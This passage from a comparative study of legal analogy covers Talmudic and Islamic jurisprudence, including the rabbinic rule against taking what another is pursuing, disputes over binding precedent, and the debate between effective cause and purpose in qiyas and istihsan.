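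Later scholars did turn cases into rules. Brandes (2018), in *From Rulings to Rules*, finds that rabbis at first settled the disputes in the Mishnah one at a time, and began using rules to decide whole classes of dispute in the time of Rabbi Yohanan. He and his school produced the basic rules. Compilers of later handbooks then treated some rulings on single disputes as general too. Rabbi Yohanan's role is odd because he distrusted general statements, although his own rules were about which sage to follow, not what the law requires people to do.

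### A poor man and a cake

One comparison in the Talmud (Kiddushin 59a) has been in use ever since. Rav Giddel was trying to buy a plot of land when Rabbi Abba bought it. Rav Giddel complained, and the complaint reached Rav Isaac Nappaha, who later asked Rabbi Abba about a poor man who is examining a cake when someone else comes and takes it. Rabbi Abba answered that people call the taker wicked. Rav Isaac asked why he had then done the same, and Rabbi Abba said he had not known that Rav Giddel wanted the land.

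The original text in Sefaria's *Babylonian Talmud, Kiddushin 59a* ends with neither rabbi taking the land. Rabbi Abba would not sell it, because it was the first he had ever bought and selling it would be a bad omen, but he offered it as a gift. Rav Giddel refused, citing the proverb that whoever hates gifts will live. Rabbi Abba would not use the land either, since Rav Giddel had been pursuing it first. It became known as the rabbis' land.

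The source case here is hypothetical, and Rabbi Abba, the man accused of wrongdoing, supplies its ruling. He accepts the comparison and pleads ignorance, though he could have replied that land is not like bread or that he was not taking food from the poor. The feature that matters at this stage is that someone else was already trying to acquire the thing.

Washofsky notes that Rav Isaac may have meant the poor man only as a figure of speech, but the codifiers treated the comparison as law. The second buyer keeps what he bought but is called "wicked", and one commentary on the *Shulchan Arukh* adds that the community should announce this in the synagogue. Moses Isserles, whose notes to that code are authoritative for Ashkenazi Jews, limited the rule to sales in which the two sides have already agreed on a price, so anyone may step in while they are still bargaining.

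### Ownerless cakes, rich men and tutors

Land and cake differ in several ways, so commentators had to decide how far the comparison extended. Rashi pictured a poor man who hopes to pick up an ownerless cake or receive one as a gift. Someone who gets it first is wicked because he attacks another person's livelihood. The relevant feature is the effort the poor man has already made.

Sefaria's *Tosfot, Kiddushin 59a* contains the main objection to this. According to a Mishnah (Bava Metzia 10a), if one person throws himself on a lost object and another picks it up, it belongs to the second. Nor does a poor man acquire produce left for the poor by spreading his cloak over it. Both men were pursuing something ownerless, yet the Mishnah contains no criticism of the person who takes it from the finder.

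Rabbenu Tam, Rashi's grandson, therefore limited the rule to buying and hiring. In his view, the rule depends on whether the second person could get the same thing elsewhere. Someone who loses a sale can, so he has no good reason to take what another person has worked for, but someone who passes up an ownerless cake may not find another.

Ohad Fixler, in a lesson for Yeshivat Har Etzion, suggests Rashi could reply that the Mishnah about the lost object settles who owns it, and that a person can lawfully own something and still have behaved badly in getting it. Rabbi Abba, after all, owned the land. This answers the objection but does not show that Rashi is right. Rashi takes his operative feature from the case of the cake and Rabbenu Tam takes his from the case of the land, and the Talmud treats the two cases as alike without explaining why.

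The *Shulchan Arukh* records one opinion that exempts ownerless things and gifts from the rule and another that makes no distinction. Washofsky describes one side of the dispute as applying the rule only to ownerless things and gifts, which can't be right, since Rav Giddel's land was for sale.

The Ran, a fourteenth-century Spanish commentator, thought the man's poverty mattered. A rich man who loses a cake has bread at home or can buy some from his neighbors, so the person who takes it is not wicked. But Rav Giddel's case seemed to show that the rule could protect a rich buyer too. The Ran replied that this was because land is hard to find. For him, the rule depends on how hard it is for the first person to replace what he lost, whereas for Rabbenu Tam it depends on whether the second person could find a replacement.

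The Tosafot tested Rabbenu Tam's version on private tutors. A tutor may not offer himself to a household that already has one, because he can find work in another house. But a father may hire a tutor away from another family, since he can say that he wants this man and that nobody else would teach his son as well. The result depends heavily on how the case is described, because a tutor who badly wanted to teach in one particular house could make the father's argument for himself.

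Solomon Luria, a sixteenth-century Polish authority, considered a man who tried to buy a town's wine license before the current holder's term had run out. He tended toward Rabbenu Tam's view and arranged such cases in four grades:

- If the thing is ownerless, or much cheaper than elsewhere, the rule does not apply.
- If someone is merely examining the cake, the person who takes it is wicked, but a court cannot act against him.
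- If someone has labored physically for an ownerless thing, such as a poor man knocking olives from a treetop, taking it counts as robbery under a rabbinic rule meant to keep the peace.
- If someone already practices a trade in a town, he can keep out a competitor from elsewhere but not a fellow resident.

Luria's grades make the strength of the first person's claim a matter of degree, where the original comparison had offered only "wicked" or nothing.

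### From land to marriage

Early authorities also applied the rule to betrothal. The Mishnah discusses a man who asks a friend to betroth a woman to him, but the friend betroths her to himself. The friend's betrothal is valid, but the Talmud says he behaved deceitfully. Maimonides goes further and calls anyone wicked who does this or something similar in buying and selling. The *Shulchan Arukh* describes the act only as deceitful.

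Moshe Feinstein, the leading authority in twentieth-century North American Orthodoxy, thought this difference in wording reflected different operative features. *Unpacking the Iggerot* (Kurtz, 2025) summarizes his explanation. Maimonides, like the Tosafot, asks whether the second man has a right to compete, and an agent gives up that right when he accepts the errand. The *Shulchan Arukh* also requires the other party to be willing. The woman had never agreed to marry the man who sent the agent, so he had nothing like a sale in progress. A simpler explanation is that the *Shulchan Arukh* kept the Talmud's word for the agent's conduct.

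In a 1956 responsum, a written answer to a legal question, Feinstein discussed whether a man may court a woman who is already seeing someone else with a view to marriage. The answer depends on how far the couple have progressed toward marriage, and at one stage on which commentator one follows. Washofsky, however, reports that Feinstein "answered in the negative" when asked to extend the rule of the cake to informal engagements.

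| Stage of the match | Rashi's view | Rabbenu Tam's view |
|---|---|---|
| The couple are still undecided. | He may court her. | He may court her. |
| They have decided to marry but have not made it formal. | He may not. | He may. |
| They have made a formal engagement. | He may not. | He may not. |

Feinstein compares a couple who are still undecided to a buyer and seller who have not agreed on a price. If another buyer may step in at that stage, another suitor certainly may, because it would be a terrible loss for the woman if she could marry only the first man who courted her.

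Once a couple has decided to marry, the question is whether the bride is more like land on the open market or an ownerless cake. Feinstein says that a rival who wants this woman more than any other cannot find her equal elsewhere. Under Rabbenu Tam's view, the rival is therefore free to try to marry her, as he would be free to try for an ownerless cake. Under Rashi's view, the first man's efforts still protect him. Rabbenu Tam's test of whether an equal can be found elsewhere, which he proposed to explain a land sale, thus produces a lenient ruling about marriage.

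After a formal engagement, a communal ban on breaking engagements applies. Feinstein adds that the rule of the cake then applies too, even in Rabbenu Tam's view. Rabbenu Tam allowed the second person to compete because he too had something to lose, but the ban has already taken away the second person's right to compete.

The questioner had found a possible counterexample. The sage Shmuel permitted betrothals during the middle days of a festival, in case another man won the woman first by praying for her. If God might grant such a prayer, perhaps competing for her is not wicked. Feinstein replied that the rival could pray for the couple to part of their own accord. He also said that God sometimes grants a request a person should not have made.

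### Do earlier decisions bind?

Jewish legal theory did not oblige Feinstein to work within the views of Rashi and Rabbenu Tam, but he did. Washofsky's *Taking Precedent Seriously* examines this gap between theory and practice, beginning with scholars' reasons for saying that precedent does not bind.

One reason is that the Talmud has no word for precedent. Hebrew speakers coined *takdim* in modern times, and Israeli courts needed the word because they had followed binding precedent since the British mandate. The lack of a Talmudic word is weak evidence, since people can follow a practice without naming it.

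A more substantial reason is that Talmudic law does not generally require a court to explain its decision. Without an explanation, a later judge cannot tell which feature of the case mattered, and an appeal court would have nothing to review. Washofsky connects this with the baraita in Bava Batra. The twelfth-century commentator Rashbam said that people often misunderstand the reason behind an actual ruling, which suggests that the rulings he had in mind were issued without stated reasons.

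Responsa, however, usually contain arguments. According to the Jewish Virtual Library entry, they also meet the baraita's condition, because someone has asked about a real case and received an answer for practice. Most authorities ranked a responsum above a code when the two conflicted. The legal scholar Eliav Shochetman, whom Washofsky quotes, gives responsa less weight because he regards them as opinions rather than actual cases. On either view, the fact that courts don't give reasons cannot explain why a fully argued responsum does not bind.

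A better explanation is the theory that the law is in the Torah and the Talmud, and that a later ruling is only evidence of what the law is. Maimonides held that all Israel must follow the Babylonian Talmud because all Israel accepted it, and he did not give later rulings the same authority. According to a Talmudic saying, a judge has only what his own eyes see. The Ran took this to mean that a judge may decide a second case differently even if it is the same as the first in every respect.

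Judgments were not entirely final even for the parties. Under the original law, either side could reopen a case by producing new evidence. To end disputes, courts began asking the parties to declare beforehand that they had no further evidence.

Authorities still disagreed about how freely a judge could depart from his predecessors. The Rabad, a twelfth-century critic of Maimonides, considered it a blatant error to depart knowingly from the rulings of past authorities. Washofsky contrasts him with the Rosh, who noted that later sages of the Talmud had disagreed with earlier ones and held that judges could do the same. If two earlier authorities conflict, the Rosh said, the judge should decide from the texts rather than simply pick one.

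Washofsky argues that rabbis defer heavily to accumulated rulings, so the idea of a judge free to rule as he sees fit poorly describes Jewish law in practice. In daily life, he argues, the law depends more on what rabbis say it is than on the text of the Talmud. His conclusion is more credible because he writes as a liberal who wants room for new interpretations, and he admits that it would help his side to say that precedent doesn't bind.

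Washofsky's main example is a responsum by Isaac ben Sheshet Perfet, a fourteenth-century authority known as the Rivash. The leaders of the Jewish community in Tunis wanted to stop Shmuel Aramah from marrying, and the Rivash agreed that the law, as Maimonides and others had stated it, supported them. But the courts had long since stopped enforcing that law, and he advised the leaders to let the wedding go ahead to avoid strife. Washofsky observes that the Rivash left the earlier authorities' reading in place as the correct law and as an ideal, but gave practical reasons for not applying it.

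One responsum cannot show how rabbis usually behave, and a skeptic could say that precedent is a weak constraint if a rabbi may praise it and then put it aside. The Rosh's own rules suggest how it constrains a judge. A judge who ruled without knowing of an earlier decision must withdraw his ruling if he learns of it and sees that he was wrong. If he already knows the decision, he may reject it only with proofs that his contemporaries accept, so a judge who disagrees with Rashi about the cake has to explain why Rashi was mistaken.

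## Does a ruling follow its trigger or its purpose?

A jurist who has found a ruling's operative feature often also knows its purpose, and in a new case the two can support different outcomes. Islamic theorists call the feature the effective cause and the purpose the wisdom (hikma), and they disagreed about which one a jurist should follow. The rabbis of the Talmud had a similar dispute about the reasons for verses.

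### The comfortable traveler and the exhausted laborer

Islamic law allows a traveler to put off fasting in Ramadan and to shorten certain daily prayers. Kamali, in *Principles of Islamic Jurisprudence*, explains that the wisdom of the fasting concession is relief from hardship, but that its effective cause is travel. Someone who crosses the country in an air-conditioned train therefore qualifies, while a laborer who has spent a hot day carrying bricks near his home does not. According to the website Questions on Islam, prayer is also shortened on any qualifying journey, even an easy one, but not because of hardship alone.

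The laborer faces a second obstacle, because the traveler's concession is an exception to the general duty to fast, and jurists usually may not extend exceptions by qiyas. The Shafi'is do extend an exception if its cause is clear. For instance, according to a report, the Prophet let people exchange dried dates for fresh ones still on the tree, although the law otherwise prohibits such unequal exchanges. The Shafi'is extend this permission to exchanging raisins for grapes because the need is similar, but the Hanafis refuse. Even the Shafi'i approach would not help the laborer as long as the cause of the concession is travel. He would need another ground for breaking his fast, such as illness.

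Kamali discusses several other rules with the same structure, two of them modern.

| Rule | Trigger | Purpose | Trigger without purpose | Purpose without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A traveler may put off fasting. | a journey | relief from hardship | a comfortable traveler | an exhausted laborer at home |
| A co-owner or neighbor has the first right to buy a property. | joint or neighboring ownership | protection from a harmful new owner | a co-owner whom the sale would not harm | a tenant whom the sale would harm |
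| Drivers must stop at a red light. | the red light | fewer accidents | an empty crossroads | a busy crossroads where the light has failed |
| A student who passes the final exams gets a law degree. | passing the exams | knowledge of law | a student who crams and forgets | a learned student who fails |

On the majority view, the ruling applies if and only if the cause is present, whether or not the wisdom is present. A judge therefore may not give the tenant the first right to buy merely because the new owner might harm him.

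### The case for a fixed trigger

The Hanafis and Shafi'is insist that a ruling's cause be observable and stable, and its wisdom, or purpose, is often neither. If the test is travel, a traveler deciding before dawn whether to fast already knows the answer, but if it were hardship, he would have to guess how tired he would be by noon.

A fixed trigger also treats people alike. Two people on the same road get the same concession, even if one complains more. If each had to decide whether he was tired enough, an easygoing person would excuse himself and a scrupulous one might fast until he was ill, and nobody else could check either decision. Kamali notes that the law likewise bases paternity on the couple's married life together, or on the father's acknowledgment, because nobody can observe conception. It bases legal adulthood on age instead of maturity of mind.

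The majority claim only that the trigger serves its purpose most of the time, so their position depends on conditions that can change. Travel is easier now than it was in the seventh century, and if most journeys became comfortable, travel would be a poor sign of hardship. The concession for travellers would probably survive, because the Qur'an names travel. A trigger that jurists had only inferred would be harder to defend once it no longer served its purpose.

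### When the purpose can be the cause

According to Kamali, the Malikis and Hanbalis do not require a cause to be constant. They reason that every ruling exists to secure a benefit or prevent a harm, so a jurist may base a qiyas directly on that benefit or harm if it is evident. Al-Amidi, a Shafi'i theorist who died in 1233, took a middle position. He allowed the wisdom to serve as the cause when it is evident and constant, and otherwise required a trigger. On his view, the objection to using hardship is the practical difficulty of measuring it, so a reliable measure of exhaustion would remove much of the objection.

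Supporters of purpose also appeal to history. An Arabic journal article, *Raising Interests and Wisdom in the Legislation of the Prophet of Mercy* (2002), argues that 'illa originally meant the Lawgiver's purpose. The term later usually meant an evident and constant feature, which jurists adopted because the purpose normally accompanies it and they could easily refer people to it. Al-Shatibi, a fourteenth-century Maliki, still defined the 'illa as the wisdom itself. Raissouni, in *The Fundamentals Principles of the Science of Maqāšid*, quotes the theologian Fakhr al-Din al-Razi as saying that the Prophet's Companions cared about producing benefit, not about the technical conditions that later jurists placed on a cause.

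The caliph Umar, a Companion, stopped paying a share of alms that the Qur'an assigns to people whose hearts the community wants to win. Shaleh (1995), in *Ibn Taymiyya's Concept of Istiḥsan*, presents this as following the spirit of the law, because the payments had strengthened Islam when it was weak and it no longer needed them after the conquests. But Umar may have judged that nobody fitted the description any more. In that case he was applying the verse's trigger to new facts, and the example doesn't show that he preferred purposes to triggers.

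Jurists did not always keep cause and purpose apart in practice. Kamali gives the example of a report that forbids a man to propose to a woman who is betrothed to someone else. He identifies the cause as preventing hostility, and extends the rule to other transactions that would provoke it. By the majority's definitions, preventing hostility is a purpose, and hostility is no easier to measure than hardship. A strict theorist could restate the cause as interfering with someone else's existing agreement. That would be easier to apply, but he would have found it by thinking about the purpose.

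Even jurists who follow purposes recognize some rulings that they cannot apply by purpose. Raissouni lists the number of daily prayers, how long a widow must wait to remarry, and how many witnesses a case requires. Jurists may see the general benefit of such rules but not the reason for the exact figure, so they have no basis for changing it.

### Istihsan

A jurist who accepts fixed triggers still has to decide what to do when one gives a bad result. One answer is istihsan, or juristic preference, departing from a qiyas in favor of a better ruling. Shaleh credits the practice to the Prophet's Companions, especially Umar, although jurists began to use the term only later. In one early use, the eighth-century jurist Iyas ibn Mu'awiya told judges to use qiyas as long as it benefited people and to turn to istihsan when it led to bad results.

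Abu Yusuf, a student of Abu Hanifa, discussed a judge who sees a man steal. By qiyas, the judge should impose the fixed penalty, presumably because seeing a theft is at least as good as hearing witnesses describe it. But Abu Yusuf ruled by istihsan that the judge may not punish the man without testimony, relying on a report from the first two caliphs. Without that requirement, a judge could order an enemy's hand amputated for a theft that never happened.

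Al-Shafi'i wrote a book against istihsan. He objected that a jurist who uses it sets aside the revealed sources in favor of his own opinion. Abu Yusuf's language gave al-Shafi'i some grounds for this. In a passage Shaleh cites, Abu Yusuf acknowledges what the qiyas prescribes, then adds, "but I have decided according to my opinion".

Later Hanafis, including al-Bazdawi and al-Sarakhsi, replied that istihsan always has a legal basis, because a jurist may abandon a qiyas only for a text, consensus, necessity or a stronger qiyas. Abu Yusuf's ruling on the thief passes this test because he had a report. The reply is convincing for texts and consensus, which outrank qiyas for al-Shafi'i too. It is weaker for necessity, since someone has to decide how much inconvenience makes a departure necessary. These Hanafis were also writing long after the practice they defended. Shaleh quotes Hallaq's view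 that the early Hanafis and Malikis often did rely on personal opinion, so al-Shafi'i's charge was probably fair for some of the rulings he knew.

The other schools were divided. Malik reportedly called istihsan nine-tenths of knowledge. Ahmad ibn Hanbal used it in a case about an investor who gives a manager money to trade with in return for a share of the profit. The manager buys goods other than those he was told to buy, but still makes a profit. By qiyas, the investor keeps the whole profit and pays the manager a fair wage. Ibn Hanbal first ruled this way, but later preferred to let them share the profit.

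Al-Shatibi defended jurists who reason like this by saying they follow the Lawgiver's purposes and not their own desires. That answers a charge of bad faith, but a sincere jurist can still be wrong about the purpose. Ibn Taymiyya, a fourteenth-century Hanbali, also required a jurist who departs from a qiyas to identify a difference between the cases, one supported by the revealed sources. He treated istihsan as a way of recognizing exceptions to a cause, and considered a qiyas that contradicts a text invalid from the start. His version of the theory seems the best because it gives an opponent something specific to dispute.

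### The widow's garment

Deuteronomy 24:17 forbids taking a widow's garment as security for a loan. The Mishnah applies this to every widow, rich or poor. The *Babylonian Talmud* (Bava Metzia 115a) attributes the Mishnah's view to Rabbi Judah, a second-century sage. His contemporary Rabbi Simeon protects only the poor widow.

Rabbi Simeon's argument depends on a nearby rule that a lender must return a poor borrower's garment every evening. Such a pledge is still useful to the lender because a debt secured by one does not lapse in the sabbatical year. Hadran's *Sanhedrin 21* explains that if the borrower were a poor widow, her neighbors would see a man come to her house every morning and evening and would suspect an affair. A lender does not have to return a rich widow's garment each night, so Rabbi Simeon concludes that he may take it, since there would be no daily visits to cause gossip.

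In Islamic terms, widowhood is the trigger and protecting the woman's reputation is the purpose. The rich widow is like the comfortable traveler. Rabbi Judah gives her the protection because the verse says "widow", while Rabbi Simeon withholds it because she doesn't need it. Maimonides later followed Rabbi Judah, and his ruling in Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Creditor and Debtor* adds that a lender who has taken such a pledge must return it even against his will.

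A purpose can widen a rule as well as narrow it. According to a note in Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Bava Metzia*, Rabbi Simeon worries in an early commentary on Deuteronomy about the reputation of any woman whom a lender visits often. If that is the reason, it applies equally to a poor woman who has never married. The next Mishnah in Bava Metzia openly extends a rule on the basis of its reason, though there the verse itself gives the reason. The Torah forbids taking millstones in pledge because whoever does so takes "a man's life to pledge", so the Mishnah forbids taking anything that people use to prepare food.

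### The king's wives

Whether a verse states its reason also matters in a dispute about kings. Deuteronomy 17:17 says that a king must not have many wives, "that his heart turn not away" from God. Rabbi Judah allowed a king any number of wives as long as they did not lead him astray. Rabbi Simeon forbade him to marry even one woman who would, and forbade many wives even if they were all like Abigail, a wife of King David whom the rabbis regarded as a model of righteousness.

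The two rabbis seem to have swapped their usual positions. Rabbi Judah now lets the reason limit the rule, and Rabbi Simeon applies the rule even where the reason is absent. The Talmud's editors explain that Rabbi Judah normally ignores the reasons for verses but makes an exception here because the Torah states this one. Rabbi Simeon would have worked out the reason for himself, so he considers the stated reason superfluous. He concludes that it adds a separate rule, that the king may not marry even one woman who would lead him astray. The ban on many wives then applies to righteous women too.

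This explanation is ingenious, but the problem may come from the attributions. In the Jerusalem Talmud, Rabbi Meir protects every widow, while Rabbi Judah distinguishes rich widows from poor ones. In that version, Rabbi Judah uses the reason for the verse in both disputes, so his position needs no special explanation.

The Mishnah also contains an anonymous opinion that simply limits the king to eighteen wives. Abraham, the Israeli rabbi cited earlier on the common denominator, suggests that Maimonides took this as a third approach, in which a law's reason does not affect its scope even when the Torah states that reason.

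### Solomon's mistake

In the same discussion (Sanhedrin 21b), Rabbi Isaac asks why the Torah usually gives no reasons for its commandments. He answers that it gave reasons for two of them, and King Solomon, "the greatest in the world", stumbled over both. The Torah forbids a king to have many wives because they would turn his heart. Solomon decided that he could have many without turning away, but when he was old, they turned his heart to other gods. The Torah also forbids a king to acquire many horses because this would lead people back to Egypt. Solomon was sure that he could avoid that too, but he ended up importing chariots from Egypt.

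Solomon knew the purpose of the rule, since the verses stated it, but he mistakenly thought that the danger did not apply to him. The story is therefore a strong argument for a fixed trigger even when the purpose is certain, at least when the person who benefits from an exception also decides whether he qualifies. A limit of eighteen wives would have stopped Solomon in time, while Rabbi Judah's version of the rule would have given him little guidance when he was choosing his wives and would have condemned him only in his old age.

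The story gives weaker support for ignoring reasons altogether. Abraham points out that a court can also err by ignoring a reason. If Rabbi Simeon is right about the widow, a court that ignores his reason wrongly denies a lender his security. One could answer that breaking a commandment is worse than losing a pledge, but this is an argument for caution, not a reason to think Rabbi Judah's reading is correct.

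Abraham prefers a different explanation, that the true reason for a law must fit its wording. If a proposed reason doesn't fit, we should correct the reason, not the law. The commentators on the widow's garment show how this could work. The Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Metzia 115a-b* (2017) reports that some of them base the rule on sympathy for an unfortunate woman, while Maimonides points to the contact that a pledge creates between lender and borrower. Sympathy fits the word "widow" better than Rabbi Simeon's explanation does, because a rich widow has also lost her husband.

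The Islamic distinction suggests a problem with this. Travel and hardship do not always coincide either, yet jurists do not reject hardship as the reason for the traveler's concession. They say the law uses a broad trigger to serve a narrower purpose. The Torah could likewise protect all widows because most of them were poor. Rabbi Simeon would then be right about the law's reason but wrong to limit its protection to poor widows.

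Abraham allows reasons to affect the law when they are self-evident, or when they help establish a verse's plain sense or the meaning of its words. These exceptions make the rule against using reasons much narrower than it sounds, and they leave room to argue about which reasons are self-evident.

### Counting the mistakes

A fixed trigger covers some people who don't need the ruling and misses others who do. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 1,000 are traveling, and that fasting would be a real hardship for 90 of them and for 45 of the 900 people at home. A concession for travelers would be wrong in 55 cases, because it would cover ten people who don't need it and miss 45 who do. A concession for hardship would be wrong only when someone misjudges hardship, so the travel rule is more accurate if that happens in more than 55 of the 1,000 cases, or 5.5%.

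The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. Everyone can see in advance whom a trigger will wrongly include or exclude, and a lawgiver who dislikes the result can add another trigger, such as illness. Mistakes about purpose depend on who is judging. They are harder to notice and may consistently favor people the judge likes or understands.

The judge must also choose which purpose to follow, and his own views can most easily influence the ruling here. Kamali describes a ruler in Muslim Spain who asked a judge, Yahya, about the penance for having intercourse during the Ramadan fast. Yahya told him to fast for sixty days. The Prophet's ruling began with freeing a slave, but Yahya thought this would be too easy for a ruler. Kamali considers the answer wrong because it changed what the text prescribes.

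Yahya's purpose was sensible, since a penance that costs nothing will not deter anyone. But he considered only the effect on the ruler. Freeing a slave also benefits the slave, just as feeding sixty poor people benefits the poor, and Yahya's ruling took away a slave's chance of freedom. A judge who kept to the text would have had a slave freed, but he would also have let a rich man break the fast whenever he was willing to pay.

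## Why did some jurists reject analogy?

Yahya, the judge in Muslim Spain, replaced the penance in the text with one that he thought would work better. Some jurists rejected qiyas altogether because they believed that it always risked putting a jurist's judgment in place of the text. *Four Scholars on the Authoritativeness of Sunni Juridical Qiyas* (Haram, 1988) explains that Muslims agreed that only God may legislate. Al-Juwayni estimated that nine-tenths of the law came from qiyas and juristic opinion, so if qiyas had no basis in revelation, jurists had made up a large part of the law themselves.

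### Three arguments against qiyas

Ibrahim al-Nazzam, a ninth-century theologian, was probably the first to reject qiyas systematically. Komath reports his main example, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A jurist who extends a ruling by comparison assumes that the law treats similar cases alike.
2. Revealed law often doesn't. It lets a man look at the hair of a beautiful slave girl, although this may arouse him, but not at the hair of a free woman, however ugly she is.
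3. Similarity therefore tells a jurist nothing about whether two cases have the same ruling.

A defender can answer that the law is consistent because the rule depends on whether the woman is free. But a jurist who knew only the rule about free women would probably think its purpose was to prevent lust, and would wrongly extend it to slave girls. The example is therefore a problem for anyone who infers a rule's cause from its purpose.

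It is less of a problem for qiyas as a whole. Al-Amidi replied to such doubts that rulings without an intelligible reason are rare, and that a method meant to give only probable results can allow for some exceptions. Al-Ghazali regarded causes as signs that God attached to rulings, so he did not think a cause had to make sense. If a text required ablution after touching a wall, touching the wall would be the cause, even if nobody could see why. This works when a text identifies the sign, but otherwise the jurist usually has to assume that the law makes sense.

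Ibn Hazm, an eleventh-century Andalusian jurist, was a committed Aristotelian who thought that legal arguments should meet the standards of logic:

1. Everything resembles everything else in some respect.
2. Resemblance alone therefore can't tell a jurist which ruling to extend to which case.
3. Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion from true premises.
4. A claim about what God commands needs such a guarantee, and qiyas can't provide one.

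Ibn Hazm is right that resemblance alone does not justify applying the ruling in one case to another, but jurists who use analogy look for an effective cause for this very reason. His argument against analogy therefore depends on his demand for deductive proof.

Al-Qadi al-Nu'man, a tenth-century Shi'i jurist, objected to what happens when many jurists use the method:

1. Probable arguments can support opposite rulings.
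2. Jurists who rely on them will therefore contradict one another.
3. God's law doesn't contradict itself.
4. Probable reasoning is therefore not a way to discover God's law.

Al-Nu'man's conclusion doesn't follow. If two travelers disagree about the direction of Mecca, at least one of them is wrong, but Mecca is still in one place. Contradictory rulings likewise show that jurists make mistakes, not that the law is inconsistent. His argument is stronger against the jurists who held that both rulings were correct.

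### What the Twelver Shi'is accept

Twelver Shi'is also object to uncertainty, but they don't reject every extension of a ruling. *Speculative Analogies* cites the Qur'an's statement that conjecture cannot provide the truth (10:36) and a report in which the Prophet holds judges to account even for correct verdicts if they reached them without a thorough investigation. Twelvers therefore extend a ruling only when the basis for doing so is definite, as with a stated cause or an a fortiori inference. The work also allows an extension when a detail in the text is only an example. If a report tells people to wash their hands after touching urine, they must also wash any other body part that touches it.

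The Twelvers deduce the ban on narcotics from a stated cause, but the deduction needs the premise that all intoxicants are unlawful. Al-Ghazali, al-Razi and al-Amidi all noticed, according to Haram, that "Wine is unlawful because it intoxicates" could refer only to the kind of intoxication that wine produces. They thought a jurist could be certain only if the text identified intoxication in general as the cause, and in that case he would be making a deduction, not a qiyas.

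On this point, three leading Sunni defenders of qiyas demanded more from a text than the Twelvers did. The Twelver reading is sensible, since most readers would naturally take the sentence about wine as a general reason. But that reading could still be wrong, so the Twelvers seem to accept a small amount of uncertainty here, which makes their disagreement with the Sunnis partly one of degree.

### The appeal to revelation

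The earliest defenders of qiyas argued from revelation rather than logic. They held that if the Prophet or his Companions had extended a Qur'anic ruling to a similar case, jurists could do the same. In a well-known report, a woman asks the Prophet whether she may perform a pilgrimage that her mother had vowed to make but died before completing. He asks whether she would pay a debt her mother owed, and says that God has a better claim to payment.

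An opponent could reply that the Prophet, unlike later jurists, received revelation. The practice of the Companions therefore mattered because they had no revelation of their own. The Andalusian jurist Ibn Rushd, grandfather of the philosopher Averroes, summed up the position as reason permitting qiyas and revelation making it obligatory. Some defenders of qiyas wanted to keep formal logic out of law entirely, and Ibn Hazm complained that they accused him of "refuting what is legal with what is logical".

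The defenders disagreed about how strong this evidence was. Haram finds that al-Shafi'i and al-Ghazali considered it conclusive, whereas al-Razi and al-Amidi thought it was not conclusive and didn't need to be. The second view is easier to defend from the texts but more vulnerable to the critics, because it uses probable reasoning to justify relying on probable reasoning.

### When may a jurist act on a probable belief?

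Abu al-Husayn al-Basri, an eleventh-century Mu'tazili theologian and jurist, thought that reason could justify qiyas too. He argued that a sensible person who sees a cracked, leaning wall moves away from it, even though it might stay up and he might walk into something worse. Likewise, if a qiyas suggests that an act is unlawful, a sensible person avoids it because doing it risks punishment in the next life.

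Al-Amidi agreed that this was prudent but denied that it was a duty. In his Ash'ari theology, only God's command creates an obligation. Opponents of qiyas also pointed out that the law sometimes forbids people to act on what is probable. For example, a judge may not rely on a single witness, however credible. If a small part of a batch of meat is carrion, nobody may eat any of it, even though any given piece is probably lawful.

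Al-Amidi accepted these examples but gave others in which the law allows uncertainty. Travelers work out the direction of prayer as best they can, courts rely on witnesses who might be lying, and jurists follow reports that may not be authentic. He concluded that revelation decides which kinds of probable belief are good enough, so a defender of qiyas must show that revelation permits the kind qiyas produces. This seems the best reply to the critics because it answers the claim that uncertainty has no place in God's law without implying that every plausible belief is a sufficient basis for a ruling.

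Al-Ghazali also had to answer the charge that qiyas was arbitrary. He admitted that a jurist can misidentify the cause or wrongly decide that the new case contains it. But a jurist who has listed the possible causes, tested them and answered objections isn't simply following his own preference, because he has reasons that other jurists can examine.

Some defenders of qiyas went further and claimed that the law could not do without it, since new cases are endless and the texts are limited. Al-Ghazali and al-Amidi, who also defended qiyas, rejected this argument. They held that God could have covered every class of case with general rules, such as a ban on all intoxicating drinks, and left jurists only to apply them. They therefore had to show that the revelation they actually had authorized qiyas.

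### How certain did al-Ghazali think qiyas could be?

Modern scholars disagree about whether al-Ghazali wanted to make qiyas certain. According to Komath, Opwis (2019) argues in *Syllogistic Logic in Islamic Legal Theory* that al-Ghazali put legal arguments into syllogisms to give their conclusions the certainty of deduction. Opwis treats yaqin, "certainty", as the key word.

Komath objects that this reading relies on the *Mustasfa*'s opening section on logic. Near the end of the book, al-Ghazali distinguishes legal qiyas from the syllogism and describes a jurist who "feels confident about the veracity of something probable". Komath therefore thinks al-Ghazali was defending defeasible reasoning, which gives good grounds for a conclusion that new information may overturn. Komath cites Opwis's chapter for that quotation, so the two accounts may be closer than they appear here.

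Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate certainty about a ruling from certainty about the duty to follow it. According to Haram, al-Ghazali placed the uncertainty in the choice of cause and in the claim that the new case contains it. If the jurist is right about both, the ruling follows. Komath is right about particular rulings, but al-Ghazali also considered it certain that God requires jurists to act on a sound qiyas. A jurist could therefore be sure that he ought to follow his conclusion without being sure that it was true.

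### The comparison with Brewer and Walton

Western theorists have had a similar argument about analogy. The logician Monroe Beardsley called it a fallacy to use an analogy as a reason for a principle, because two things that share many features may still differ in others. His objection is close to Ibn Hazm's. The legal theorist Larry Alexander objected that judges make mistakes, so arguing from their earlier decisions may repeat them. This objection doesn't apply to a qiyas that starts from a ruling in revelation.

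Scott Brewer, whose analysis of the steamboat case appeared earlier, answers such skeptics by dividing analogy into steps. Komath illustrates them with a police dog that sniffs closed luggage in a public place and signals that it contains drugs. The judge must decide whether this is a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, which limits police searches in the United States. Four earlier cases may help:

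| What the police did | Search? |
|---|---|
| saw something in plain view in a public place | no |
| opened luggage and saw what was inside | yes |
| overheard a conversation in a public place | no |
| secretly listened to a conversation in a private place | yes |

The judge proposes a rule that explains these results, checks it against the reasons behind the law and against other legal doctrines, and then applies it to the dog sniff. The rule might be that police conduct a search whenever they discover something a person has kept hidden, which would make the sniff a search. It might instead be that they conduct a search only when they intrude into a private space, in which case the sniff probably wouldn't be one. Both rules fit all four cases, just as intoxication and odor both fit the rulings on wine, so the judge has to choose between them by considering what the law is meant to protect.

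Critics of Brewer say that once the judge has the rule, the analogy is redundant. Al-Ghazali and his successors would largely have agreed, since they classed applying a conclusively known cause to a new case as deduction. The source case still matters when the cause is uncertain, because it is the evidence for the cause.

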